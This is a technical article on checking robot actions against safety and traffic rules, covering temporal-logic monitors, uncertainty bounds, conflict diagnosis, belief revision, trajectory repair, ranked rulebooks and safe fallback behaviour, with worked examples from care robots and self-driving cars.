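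Running times can also be unpredictable. In the same tests, one solver took anywhere from 240 to 878 seconds to complete the largest task in six runs on the same machine, and the researchers could not explain the variation. A robot therefore needs a time limit for each check and a set response when the solver exceeds it. AWS's service returns a separate result, "too complex", for inputs it can't process in time. A cautious check has to treat a timeout as a failure, because the solver has not yet ruled out that the action breaks a rule.

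### Deciding when to be cautious

A cautious check gives every possible combination the same weight, so a one-in-a-million case can block an action as easily as a likely one. The threshold at which the robot stops treating a fact as undecided determines how often this happens. In *GEO-SAT*, Henderson, Lessen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep more of the probabilities. They represent the robot's knowledge as a geometrical shape and use it both to look for satisfying assignments and to estimate how probable each fact is. The probability calculation is efficient when the facts are independent, and otherwise gives an approximation. Many facts in a home are related. For example, a resident in the bathroom is more likely to be undressed. A care robot would therefore often have to rely on the approximation.

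Another option is to reserve the strictest checks for actions the robot can't undo. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* tests this idea with a simulated repair robot at an uncrewed base on the Moon. A power unit has failed, and the only working replacement module is inside another unit that is still switched on. Removing it would permanently damage a connector, so the robot needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive. While it waits, the robot carries out reversible steps, such as taking out the failed module, even if it hasn't confirmed all the facts they depend on. It removes the working module only after verifying every condition for doing so.

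In 21,000 simulated trials with correct observations, the robot that verified conditions selectively never took an irreversible action under false conditions. A robot that always acted on its assumptions did so in 7% of the trials. The selective robot's median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a robot that verified the conditions for every action.

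This check is simpler than the general cautious check because the robot only has to look up whether each listed condition is known to be true. It doesn't need a solver, but it protects only against dangers that an engineer has listed. The engineer also has to decide correctly which actions are reversible. Opening a pair of curtains, for example, could let a neighbour see the resident undressed, which closing them wouldn't undo. The paper's definition would still count opening them as reversible, because the robot can close them again, unless the robot's description of the world also recorded whether a neighbour had seen the resident undressed.

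## Checking rules about time and duration

A cautious check examines a single moment. This is enough for a ban on opening the curtains while the resident is undressed, but not for a rule such as "stop before the line for three seconds". A delivery robot that has just stopped and one that has already waited three seconds have the same position and speed, so the current facts don't show which may go. "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request" causes a similar problem, because closed curtains are acceptable ten minutes after a request but a violation after 31.

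To test rules about time and duration, the robot needs a *monitor*, which checks the run step by step and stores whatever the rules depend on. Engineers also need a language that can describe order and time.

### Always, eventually and until

*Linear temporal logic* adds a few operators to ordinary logic. They apply to a sequence of moments instead of just one:

- *Always p* means that *p* is true now and at every later moment.
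- *Eventually p* means that *p* is true now or at some later moment.
- *p until q* means that *q* becomes true at some point, and *p* is true at every moment before that.

A rule about time can require that something always holds, that it eventually happens, or that it holds until something else happens. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left" as examples of the first two. For the third, *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) uses Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, under which a car at a stop sign must stay stopped until there is a safe gap in the traffic.

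"Until" is stricter here than in everyday English, because *q* has to happen. A car that waits forever at a busy junction would break Rule 171 as written in this logic, even though a driving examiner would not object. Engineers can avoid this with a weaker "until" that also allows *q* never to happen.

Plain linear temporal logic measures time in steps rather than seconds. If the robot takes one reading per second, 30 minutes is 1,800 steps. Timed versions of the logic attach the time limit to an operator such as "eventually", so the curtains rule becomes "always, if the resident asks, then eventually, within 30 minutes, the curtains open".

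### A monitor for the stop line

A monitor can be a small timed automaton, like those Alves and Schwammberger built for junction rules. For example, an automaton that checks that a robot stops for three seconds before it crosses a line needs four states and a clock.

| State | What the robot does next | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | keeps moving behind the line | Approaching |
| Approaching | stops behind the line | Waiting, with the clock set to 0 |
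| Approaching | crosses the line | **Violated** |
| Waiting | stays still, clock below 3 seconds | Waiting |
| Waiting | stays still, clock at 3 seconds | **Satisfied** |
| Waiting | rolls forward behind the line | Approaching |
| Waiting | crosses the line | **Violated** |

Suppose the robot stops at second 10, creeps forward at 12.5 and stops again at 13. The clock restarts, so the monitor reaches "satisfied" at second 16. If the robot crosses at 15.5, the monitor reports a violation, because the robot has stood still for five seconds in total but never for three in a row.

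Programs can build monitors from formulas automatically. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) describes the standard method for untimed rules, which builds one automaton for the rule and another for its negation. Each automaton tracks whether the run so far could still continue in a way that satisfies its formula. In the paper's tests of an extended version, the time to build a monitor grew exponentially with the length of the formula, but the monitor is built before the robot starts. The time to check a run grew only in proportion to the run's length, so each new reading took about the same time to process.

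### Satisfied, violated or undecided

The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run obeys the rule, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. Bollig (2026) proves in his lecture notes, *Runtime Verification*, that the first two verdicts are final.

Most safety rules start with "always", and a monitor for such a rule normally stays at "undecided" for as long as the robot behaves well. If the robot opens the curtains 20 minutes after a request, it has met the deadline for that request but could still miss the next one. "Undecided" therefore shouldn't trigger an alarm by itself, because the alarm would sound continuously even while the robot was behaving well.

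A monitor can never reach a verdict on some rules. One example is "the robot always eventually returns to its charger", which requires the robot to keep returning but sets no limit on the time between visits. A robot that has been away for a month may still return tomorrow, and one that has returned every night for ten years may never return again, so the monitor can't report either a violation or success. Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect violations. If the rule is "the robot never spends more than 24 hours away from its charger", the robot breaks it as soon as it has been away for longer than that.

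Missing a deadline produces no event. If the curtains are still closed at the 30-minute deadline, nothing has changed since minute 29. A monitor that runs only when something happens would not detect the violation until the next event, perhaps hours later. Bollig uses a similar example to show why real-time monitors may need timeouts.

Wording rules in terms of the past also helps. A monitor that looks ahead may need a separate timer for each request. But opening the curtains answers all outstanding requests at once, so the engineer can write the rule as "no unanswered request is ever more than 30 minutes old", and the monitor only has to store the time of the oldest one. Bollig proves that timed rules consisting of "always" and a condition on the past never get permanently stuck at "undecided".

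### How close the robot came

A yes-or-no verdict is the same for a robot that passes one centimetre outside the limit and one that passes a metre outside it. *Signal temporal logic* applies the same operators to measured quantities such as distance and speed, and it can also give a *robustness margin*, which is positive if the robot obeyed the rule and negative if the robot broke it. For "always", the margin is the smallest value over time, and for "eventually" it is the largest. For "and", it is the smaller of the two margins, and "not" reverses the sign.

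Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1.0 m from a person, and its sensor reads 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15 m. The margins are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.15 m, so the margin for the whole period is the smallest of these, 0.1 m. Now suppose each reading may be wrong by up to 0.15 m in either direction.

| Reading (m) | Margin (m) | Lowest possible margin (m) | Highest possible margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
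| 1.10 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| **Whole period** | **0.10** | **−0.05** | **0.25** |

Every reading was above the limit, but the person may have been as close as 0.95 m, so the verdict has to be "undecided". With a maximum error of 0.05 m, the verdict for these three readings would be "satisfied". In this example, the monitor can give a definite verdict only when the absolute value of the margin is greater than the maximum error.

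This "undecided" has a different cause from the one in the curtains example, where the result depended on what happened next. The three moments here are already over, so watching the robot for longer will help only if later readings reveal something about the earlier errors.

The monitor also cannot detect what happens between readings. If they are 0.1 seconds apart and the distance can change by 1.5 metres per second, the person could have come within 1.05 m between the second and third readings, even with a perfect sensor. Margins can also mislead when a rule combines different units. "At least 1 m away and slower than 0.5 metres per second" combines metres with metres per second, so an engineer has to decide what change in speed is equivalent to a metre of distance.

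### Events that the monitor can't observe

If the monitor treats everything it doesn't observe as false, it repeats the closed-world mistake, and its wrong verdicts are final. Ferrando and Malvone show this with a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. Its monitor sometimes can't distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one kind of radiation from another. In their example, the rover finds a cut in the first barrel, detects gamma radiation and starts back to base while it is at the second. An ordinary monitor receives neither the cut nor the radiation, and gets two rules wrong:

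- It reports that the rover passed an undamaged barrel and went on to the next, although both barrels were damaged.
- It reports that the rover broke a rule against abandoning the mission when there is no gamma radiation, although there was some.

The improved monitor stores "known true" and "known false" separately and has six verdicts instead of three. The additional verdicts cover rules that the monitor will never settle, rules that it may still find satisfied but never violated, and rules that it may still find violated but never satisfied. It no longer makes either mistake. In the first case, it reports that the rule is undecided and that it will never observe a violation, and the rover could respond by taking another picture.

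Another proposal is a *rational monitor*, which chooses what to observe. Suppose it can use at most 3 units of resources at a time, and that telling cuts from stains takes 2 and telling the kinds of radiation apart takes 3. It can't do both at once, but it can switch between them every two steps. Switching let it detect a violation of a combined rule that a monitor with a fixed choice missed. However, it succeeded only because it checked the radiation first, and that order came from a tie-breaking rule that favours the larger group of confusable events.

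In a million runs with random rules and events, a better way of choosing observations reduced the share of permanently unsettled verdicts from 3.0% to 1.7%. The share of "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts barely changed, at 45.1% and 45.3%. Random rules are a hard test because there is often nothing useful to observe, but the result gives little reason to expect large gains.

A monitor can sometimes infer a hidden event from its consequences. Suppose a cup slips in the robot's gripper where no camera can see it. Bollig's notes distinguish cases like these:

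- If a slip always changes the next reading from a weight sensor, the monitor can detect it one step later.
- If a slip always changes the reading eventually, but after any length of time, the monitor will detect it, but nobody can promise by when.
- If a slip changes nothing the robot can measure, no monitor will ever detect it.

A program can use a model of the robot to work out in advance whether the monitor will always detect a fault within a fixed time, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurately the model describes the robot.

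### Using assumptions to settle a verdict

Storing "unknown" for each missing value loses the connections between values. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) keeps those connections by giving each missing value a name, like *x* in algebra.

In the first example, the monitor adds up a processor's last three load readings, and the total may not exceed 15. The first reading, *x*, is missing but must be between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. After the third reading, the total is *x* + 9, which is at most 14. For the fourth, the monitor adds 7 and subtracts the oldest reading, *x*. A monitor that stores only ranges takes 10 to 14, adds 7, subtracts 1 to 5 and gets 12 to 20, so it can't tell whether the total exceeds 15. A monitor that stores *x* as a symbol gets *x* + 9 + 7 − *x* = 16, which violates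 the limit whatever *x* was.

The same idea can settle the distance example. Suppose the engineer knows the sensor's error is the same in every reading, perhaps because someone mounted it slightly off-centre. Later, the robot parks exactly 0.50 m from a post and the sensor reads 0.45 m. The earlier readings must also have been 0.05 m too low, so the person was never closer than 1.15 m and the verdict changes from "undecided" to "satisfied".

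Kallwies and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of recorded data. The first came from two drives, and a monitor of about 50 formulas checked whether each was a valid test of the car's emissions. The monitor still reached the correct verdict when a fifth of the values were uncertain by up to 7%. When values were missing, it could not reach a verdict until the team added assumptions, such as that speed and altitude change little between readings. It then reached the correct verdict with up to 4% of the values missing.

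The second test was to find 14 heartbeats in 2,700 readings from a heart monitor. The symbolic monitor found every beat when a fifth of the readings were uncertain by up to 20%, while a monitor using ranges became less and less accurate even when only 5% of the readings were uncertain. After a burst of missing readings, the symbolic monitor recovered but the range-based one never did. With the added assumption that beats are at least half a second apart, the symbolic monitor could identify a beat immediately after a burst.

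That assumption is reasonable for a healthy person at rest, but some heart patients have beats that come too early, and a monitor that rules out such beats could misread the recordings that matter most. False assumptions can lead the monitor to a definite verdict that is wrong. Contradictory assumptions can rule out both "satisfied" and "violated", so the monitor has to test for that case separately, as in a cautious check.

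Speed and memory are also obstacles. The prototype took 97 milliseconds to process each heart reading, but readings arrive about every 3 milliseconds, so it was roughly 30 times too slow to run live. Every missing value also adds a name to store. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a monitor can merge old names to keep its memory fixed without losing precision if its rules use only true-or-false values, or only sums of numbers. No such method works in general for rules that mix the two, such as "the distance is at least 1 m". The monitor can still keep its memory fixed and avoid wrong verdicts, but it will sometimes report "undecided" when the full history would have allowed a definite verdict.

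### Statistical error bounds

All this depends on a known limit for the error, which few cameras or prediction programs come with. *Conformal prediction* estimates one from test runs in which engineers know the right answers. For a rule that covers a whole run, they take the largest error in each run and sort these errors by size. If they have *n* runs and accept a failure probability of α, they use the error in position *k*:

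*k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up*

With 99 runs and α = 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.12 m, there is at least a 90% probability that all errors in a new run will be at most 0.12 m. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but a 90% guarantee takes at least 9 runs, a 99% guarantee at least 99, and a 99.9% guarantee at least 999.

A monitor can apply such a bound to the robot's predicted path. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates the lowest margin among all paths within the bounds and triggers a safety override if that margin is negative. A negative margin shows only that a violation is possible, so the override will sometimes stop a robot that would not have broken the rule.

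The guarantee assumes that the test runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Runs in a bright laboratory and a run in a dim bedroom are not exchangeable. The override can also break the assumption, since a robot that keeps stopping produces different runs from the ones used for testing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, note that real settings often violate the assumption. They give more weight to test runs that resemble the robot's new surroundings, which requires some data from those surroundings. Engineers can also widen the bounds, which works if they can limit how different the new conditions are.

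Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all runs. If the robot rarely enters the bathroom, a 90% bound could hold in 99% of runs in the lounge but only half of runs in the bathroom.

### Monitoring images without naming the facts

The monitors described so far rely on named facts, such as "the gripper is holding the cup", and each fact may require its own detector. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to write rules without named facts. A trained network converts each camera image into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The engineer supplies reference pictures for a condition, which counts as true while the current embedding is within a set distance of the nearest reference embedding. Rules can then apply "always",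 "eventually" and "until" to these conditions as before.

In one example, the reference pictures show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped. Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The first three frames pass. The fourth, in which the robot grasps the object, gives a margin of about −0.02, so the monitor reports a violation.

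The team chose thresholds in two ways. One gives the best F1 score on labelled examples. The other uses conformal prediction, so that in at least 90% of new runs the monitor recognises every frame in which the condition is true. The second method suits a condition such as "the robot is near the obstacle", where a miss is dangerous. It is less suitable for "the cup is safely on the table", because a threshold generous enough to avoid misses makes the robot more likely to let go too soon.

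In a simple driving simulation, the monitor scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on individual conditions and always got the order of two goals right. The conformal threshold raised the share of frames detected at the first goal from 83% to 93%, but the share fell from 94% to 92% for the obstacle, where misses matter most.

The next test used simulated robot arms. The two rival methods also use embeddings, but they measure how much an image differs from images of successful runs.

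| F1 score | Embedding logic, best-F1 threshold | Embedding logic, conformal threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | **0.817** | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

The new method did best on average, but only by a small margin, and with the conformal threshold it did no better than logpZO.

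On five recordings of real robots, the monitor averaged 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model. But Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so the comparison is little guide to how current ones would do. In a more informative test on 15 recordings, the monitor got the order "grasp, then release" right every time, but only 16% of the frames it labelled as releases were correct. An open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. The reported figures imply that the monitor detected a release in almost every frame. The ordering test could not expose this because every recording did contain a grasp followed by a release.

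For that test, the team took the correct answers from the gripper's position sensor. A robot with such a sensor could monitor the rule more reliably with an ordinary named fact. Embeddings are more useful for conditions that no simple sensor measures. An engineer can add a new condition by supplying pictures and choosing a threshold, without training another detector.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't fully interpret these conditions. A resident would understand a robot that said "I left the curtains closed because you are undressed", but "this image is 0.02 too far from the reference images" wouldn't explain the robot's decision. The margin also has no physical unit, so nobody can compare it with a sensor error in metres.

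Without names, the checker also can't apply the physical rules. It can't deduce that a cup in the gripper is not on the table, or detect a contradiction when the cup seems to be in both places, because each condition is only a distance to a set of pictures. Nor can the monitor mark a condition as "unknown". If a wardrobe door fills the image, the embedding will probably be far from every picture of an undressed resident, and the monitor will treat "undressed" as false.

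Engineers can recover some of this by naming the conditions anyway. They can store the comparison's result as "the cup is on the table", write physical rules about that condition, and use two thresholds instead of one, so that distances between them count as unknown. The embedding is then one more detector, which engineers have to calibrate like any other.

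## What the robot should do when a check fails

Suppose a care robot is about to hand a resident a cup of tea. Its camera software has stored "the robot is holding the cup", but its gripper sensor has stored "the gripper is empty". Under a physical rule, these can't both be true, so the checker reports a contradiction. Qu and Veres's method doesn't cover how the robot should respond. They expect a robot to settle most contradictions by means other than logic, such as taking more readings, moving its camera for a better view or choosing another action.

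Which response fits depends on what failed and how much time the robot has:

| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Find the cause | the robot can safely wait for a few solver queries |
| Look again | a sensor can settle the doubtful fact before the robot has to act |
| Give up a fact | the stored facts still contradict one another after another look |
| Change the plan | the facts are consistent, but the planned action breaks a rule |
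| Relax a lower-ranked rule | every available plan breaks some rule |
| Fall back | no checked plan is ready in time |
| Ask a person | the person knows the missing fact or has the right to decide, and the robot can safely wait |

A robot with plenty of time can work down this list. If the resident is already reaching for the cup, the robot needs to switch to a safe fallback first and can look for the cause of the failed check afterwards.

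### Finding the smallest contradiction

The robot may have stored hundreds of facts and rules, most of them unrelated to the cup. A *minimal conflict set* is a set of facts and rules that contradict one another but would be consistent if any one of them were removed. Here the set contains the camera's fact, the gripper sensor's fact and the physical rule. It lists the statements that produce the contradiction, whereas a counterexample from the consistency test traces how the contradiction arises.

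The checker can find such a set by leaving out one statement at a time and running the solver again. If the remaining statements are still contradictory, the contradiction doesn't depend on the one left out, and the checker discards it. Otherwise, the checker puts it back. With 40 statements this takes 40 queries, or fewer if the checker starts from an unsatisfiable core the solver has already produced.

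The physical rule belongs in the set because it could be wrong. If the robot has hooked a finger through the handle, the cup hangs from the gripper while nothing presses on the sensor, and both reports are correct. A conflict with a behaviour rule, however, is a reason to change the action, because a robot that breaks "do not spill hot drinks" hasn't shown the rule to be false.

In fault diagnosis, a conflict is a set of components that can't all be working, given what is known about the system (*How should I compute my candidates?*, 2022). One fault can cause several conflicts. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) studies how to find the components whose failure would explain why a system isn't behaving as its description predicts.

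Suppose a weight sensor in the table also reports that the cup is on the table. The camera now conflicts with both the gripper sensor and the table sensor. An explanation has to include at least one member of each conflict, so if the physical rules are right, there are two minimal explanations. Either the camera is wrong, or both the gripper and table sensors are. Stern, Kalech and colleagues point out that, conversely, every conflict includes at least one member of every explanation, and they use this to search for conflicts and explanations together.

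### Which sensor to doubt

Suppose the camera is right 90% of the time and the gripper sensor 99%, and their errors are independent. That gives four possibilities:

| Camera | Gripper sensor | Probability | Compatible with the physical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | **no** |
| wrong | right | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | yes |
| right | wrong | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | yes |
| wrong | wrong | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | yes, if the robot is holding something else |

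Without the impossible case, the probabilities add up to 0.109. The cases where the camera is wrong add up to 0.1, so the chance that the camera is wrong is 0.1/0.109, or about 92%. This is a good reason to check the camera first, but not to open the gripper, because about one time in eleven the gripper isn't empty and the robot would drop whatever it was holding.

Average error rates can point to the wrong sensor. Suppose the gripper sensor misses half of all paper cups because they are light, and the camera shows a paper cup. The chance that the camera is wrong is then only 0.1/0.55, or about 18%.

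The multiplication in the table is also valid only if the errors are independent. With two sensors and these error rates, the chance that the camera is wrong stays between 91% and 100% however much their errors overlap. A shared cause of error matters more when the robot counts several sensors as independent evidence.

If the table sensor is also right 99% of the time and all the errors are independent, the camera can be right only if both other sensors are wrong. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00009, which makes the camera 99.9% likely to be wrong. But if all the gripper and table sensors' errors come from a shared controller that sometimes repeats old readings, the two sensors always fail together. The probability that the camera is right and both of them are wrong rises to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the chance that the camera is wrong falls back to 92%, so the third sensor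 adds nothing. If the camera's data came through the same controller, all three might agree on an old state of the world, and no check would fail.

A more independent test would be to lift the arm slightly and measure whether the motors are carrying extra weight.

### Giving up a fact

If the robot can't settle the matter by looking, it has to remove something from its stored facts. Logicians study this problem under the name *belief revision*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three operations in the standard theory, which is called AGM after the initials of its authors:

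- *Expansion* adds a statement and removes nothing.
- *Contraction* removes a statement and adds nothing.
- *Revision* adds a statement and removes others so that the result is consistent.

If a robot has recorded that it is holding the cup and simply adds "the gripper is empty", which is called expansion, its facts become contradictory. AGM revision always accepts the new statement, so it would remove the statement that the robot is holding the cup, but the robot's latest reading may be the mistaken one. Contraction is safer here because the robot can withdraw both reports. Both facts then become unknown, and a cautious check will stop the robot from opening the gripper over the resident's lap.

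When the robot removes a fact, it must also remove the conclusions that depended on it. If it deduced from the camera's report that the table was clear, it has to withdraw that conclusion too, or it may put a plate down on the cup. In the AGM theory of belief revision, a set of beliefs contains all its logical consequences, which makes it infinite. A robot can store only a finite list, so it needs to record which facts each conclusion came from.

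The theory also ranks statements by how reluctant a reasoner should be to give them up. A robot might rank well-tested physical rules above sensor readings, and reliable sensors above unreliable ones. A fixed ranking of sensors is risky, as the paper cup example shows.

### Repairing a plan that breaks a rule

When the facts are consistent and only the planned action breaks a rule, the robot can keep its facts and change the plan. Often it tests the next candidate, though some checkers, including RoboGuard, construct a replacement. A moving car has little time to plan a new path from scratch. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps as much of the old path as it can and replaces the rest.

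*Satisfiability modulo theories* combines an ordinary satisfiability solver with another solver for a particular subject, in this case how cars move. For example, the program rewrites the rule about stopping for three seconds before a line as a list of alternatives, any of which is enough to satisfy it. One is that the car has already stood still for three seconds, and another is that the line stays in front of the car for the whole plan. The repair then takes four steps:

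1. The satisfiability solver picks the alternative that looks easiest to make true, judging by how close the current plan comes to it.
2. The motion solver estimates the latest moment at which the car could still achieve this by braking, accelerating or steering.
3. From that moment on, it calculates the *reachable set*, which contains the positions and speeds the car can get to while obeying the rule. If the set is empty, the satisfiability solver tries another alternative.
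4. An optimiser chooses a smooth path within the set, and a monitor checks the path before the car follows it.

In the stop-line example, the solver first tried a way of satisfying the rule that depended on the past, which no manoeuvre can change. It then selected the option of keeping the car behind the line. The original plan would have broken the rule after 3.0 seconds. The repaired plan matches the original for the first 2.4 seconds, and then the car brakes.

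The team compared repair with two ways of planning a whole new path, using 150 scenarios from recorded German traffic in which a car broke a rule. These are the shares of violations that each method fixed:

| Rules broken | Repair | New path by optimisation | New path by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Stop line | **98.9%** | 69.7% | 67.0% |
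| Right of way at a junction | **75.0%** | 33.3% | 32.4% |

Repair took 114 milliseconds on average, and more than 96% of repairs took less than 200 milliseconds. Planning a new path took between 0.2 and 2.4 seconds in three worked examples. Repair's advantage on the motorway rules is mostly speed. At junctions, it also finds lawful paths that the other methods miss, though it still failed in a quarter of the right-of-way cases. In some of these cases the recorded car had no lawful path left, and in others the program's approximations were too rough.

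Lin and colleagues also tested repair on a Volkswagen van whose own planner ignored stop lines. With the repair, the van stopped at the line but waited about five seconds instead of three, because processing the sensor data slowed down everything else. The extra wait is harmless at a stop line, but a similar delay could ruin an emergency manoeuvre.

### Breaking the least important rule

If no lawful path exists, one of the options that Lin and colleagues suggest is a path that breaks the rules as little as possible. This approach is known as *minimum-violation planning*. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, sorted a car's rules into three classes, starting with the most important:

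1. Stay off the pavement.
2. Do not cross a solid centre line.
3. Drive in the correct direction, and do not cross a dotted centre line.

Every plan gets a score for each class, and the planner compares the scores in order, the way a dictionary orders words. So a plan that stays off the pavement always beats one that doesn't, however many lines it crosses. In one simulation, the planner's early path scored (0, 2, 48.1), meaning it crossed a solid line twice. With more computing time, the planner found a path that scored (0, 1, 25.17).

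A strict order can have odd results. In another simulation, the planner took a much longer route to reduce the third score from 28.3 to 1.6, because journey time counts only when the rule scores are equal. Within a class, the result depends on weights. Time in the wrong direction had a weight of 1, and each crossing of a dotted line had a weight of 10. With two obstacles in a row, the car stayed in the oncoming lane between them because this scored 84.1, while returning to its own lane would have scored 87.4. Staying there is sensible only if nobody is coming the other way, and the obstacles in the simulation didn't move. The team also ran the planner on a golf cart in Singapore, which overtook a stalled car at about 10 kilometres per hour.

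In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a more general version for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a ranked set of rules, each with a score for how badly an outcome breaks it, where 0 means full compliance. The score for a speed limit can be the time spent above it. For collisions with people, it can be the energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone will still brake. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. A car may therefore cross a double line to avoid a crash.

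Designers can leave some rules unranked, so the rulebook doesn't always determine which outcome is better. In one of the paper's examples, though, the ranking determines whether a car hits an obstacle in its own lane or swerves and hits an oncoming vehicle. The rule against collisions that are the car's fault ranks above the rule against other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle, and it would do so even if swerving would injure fewer people.

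A ranking also makes it possible to explain afterwards why the car broke a rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* relates such choices to the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse a driver who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. The original rulebooks compare the outcomes of plans as if those outcomes were known in advance. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends them to uncertain outcomes, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies a similar idea to controlling the vehicle.

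Following a strict ranking can take too long on the road, because the program has to solve one class of rules, hold that result fixed and then solve the next. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) solves all the classes at once, with much larger penalties for breaking the important rules. The controller replans ten times a second and records how far it relaxed each rule. The median calculation took 28 milliseconds and the longest took 104.

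However, the ranking is no longer guaranteed. The controller squares each violation before multiplying it by a weight, so small violations add very little penalty. For example, with invented weights of 1,000 for safety and 1 for comfort, a safety violation of 0.01 gets a penalty of 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1, while a comfort violation of 1 gets a penalty of 1. The controller would accept the small safety violation to avoid the comfort violation. In 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic, it obeyed 16 safety and traffic rules almost exactly as well as the recorded drivers on average. But compliance fell by 2.3 percentage points for the speed limit and by 2.1 for staying on the drivable surface.

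### Rankings that depend on the situation

A single ranking of the rules may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress can outrank staying on the correct side of the road. Behaving predictably matters more than usual at a busy junction, and a car with weak brakes should give more weight to keeping its distance. The paper's 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so the team sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups.

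They then compared their rankings with people's preferences between possible paths in 92 driving scenarios. One fixed ranking agreed with the majority preference 81% of the time. Choosing the best ranking for each scenario, with the most safety-critical rules always on top, raised this to 86%. The true gain is probably smaller, because the team used the same preferences to choose the rankings and to score them. A typical person agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, only slightly more often than the fixed ranking.

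In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The fixed ranking favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

If a robot ranks its rules differently in different situations, a perception error can also make it use the wrong ranking. A car that gives keeping its distance a higher priority when its brakes are weak has to detect that they are weak. A home robot might normally rank a resident's privacy in the bathroom above its duty to check on her, and reverse the order after a fall. If it mistakes a dropped shampoo bottle for a fall, it will walk in on her even though its rules are consistent.

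### Getting back to a safe state

Sometimes the robot is already breaking a rule when it runs the check, perhaps because somebody pushed it or pressed a button. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023) prepare for this in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*. Their robot carries workpieces around a demonstration factory on a small conveyor belt. The belt must be off in the corridor and at the charging station, because a running belt could drop a workpiece near people.

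The designers list each action's intended result and the other results that could occur. For example, a robot that sets off for a workstation may stay in the corridor because the workstation is occupied. The planner uses only the intended results to plan how to reach its goals, but it allows an action only if every listed result is safe. It produces a table that lists the robot's action for each possible state, including states that no planned action should lead to. If someone switches the belt on in the corridor, the robot looks up that state and stops the belt. If several actions would restore safety, the planner chooses the quickest.

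A model with 32 states took two to three seconds to solve on a laptop processor, and one with 2,688 states took about 75 seconds. The model is solved before the robot starts work, so the robot only looks up the answer at run time. The main limitation is that the planner must be able to restore safety in one step. If a robot had to put down a box before it could stop its belt, the planner would find no solution, though it would report the gap at design time.

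### Stopping safely

Stopping, the obvious fallback, can be dangerous when the robot is halfway through an action. A robot that freezes while helping someone into a jumper may leave her head covered and her arms trapped. Pulling over is not always safe either. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi that was pulling over dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states for industrial robots that lose their authorisation mid-action. Existing standards for packaging machines and batch processes, and the positions valves take when the power fails, may already define some, but engineers should verify that these cover every case. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random moments in tests and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. Engineers should also record how quickly the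 withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit.

The same approach works for a failed check. The right fallback for the cup of tea changes during the task:

| When the check fails | If the robot simply stops | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is reaching for the cup | nothing happens | stop |
| The robot is carrying the cup | it blocks the way with a hot drink | put the cup on its own tray |
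| The robot and the resident both hold the cup | she may pull against a locked grip | keep still, and release as she takes the weight |

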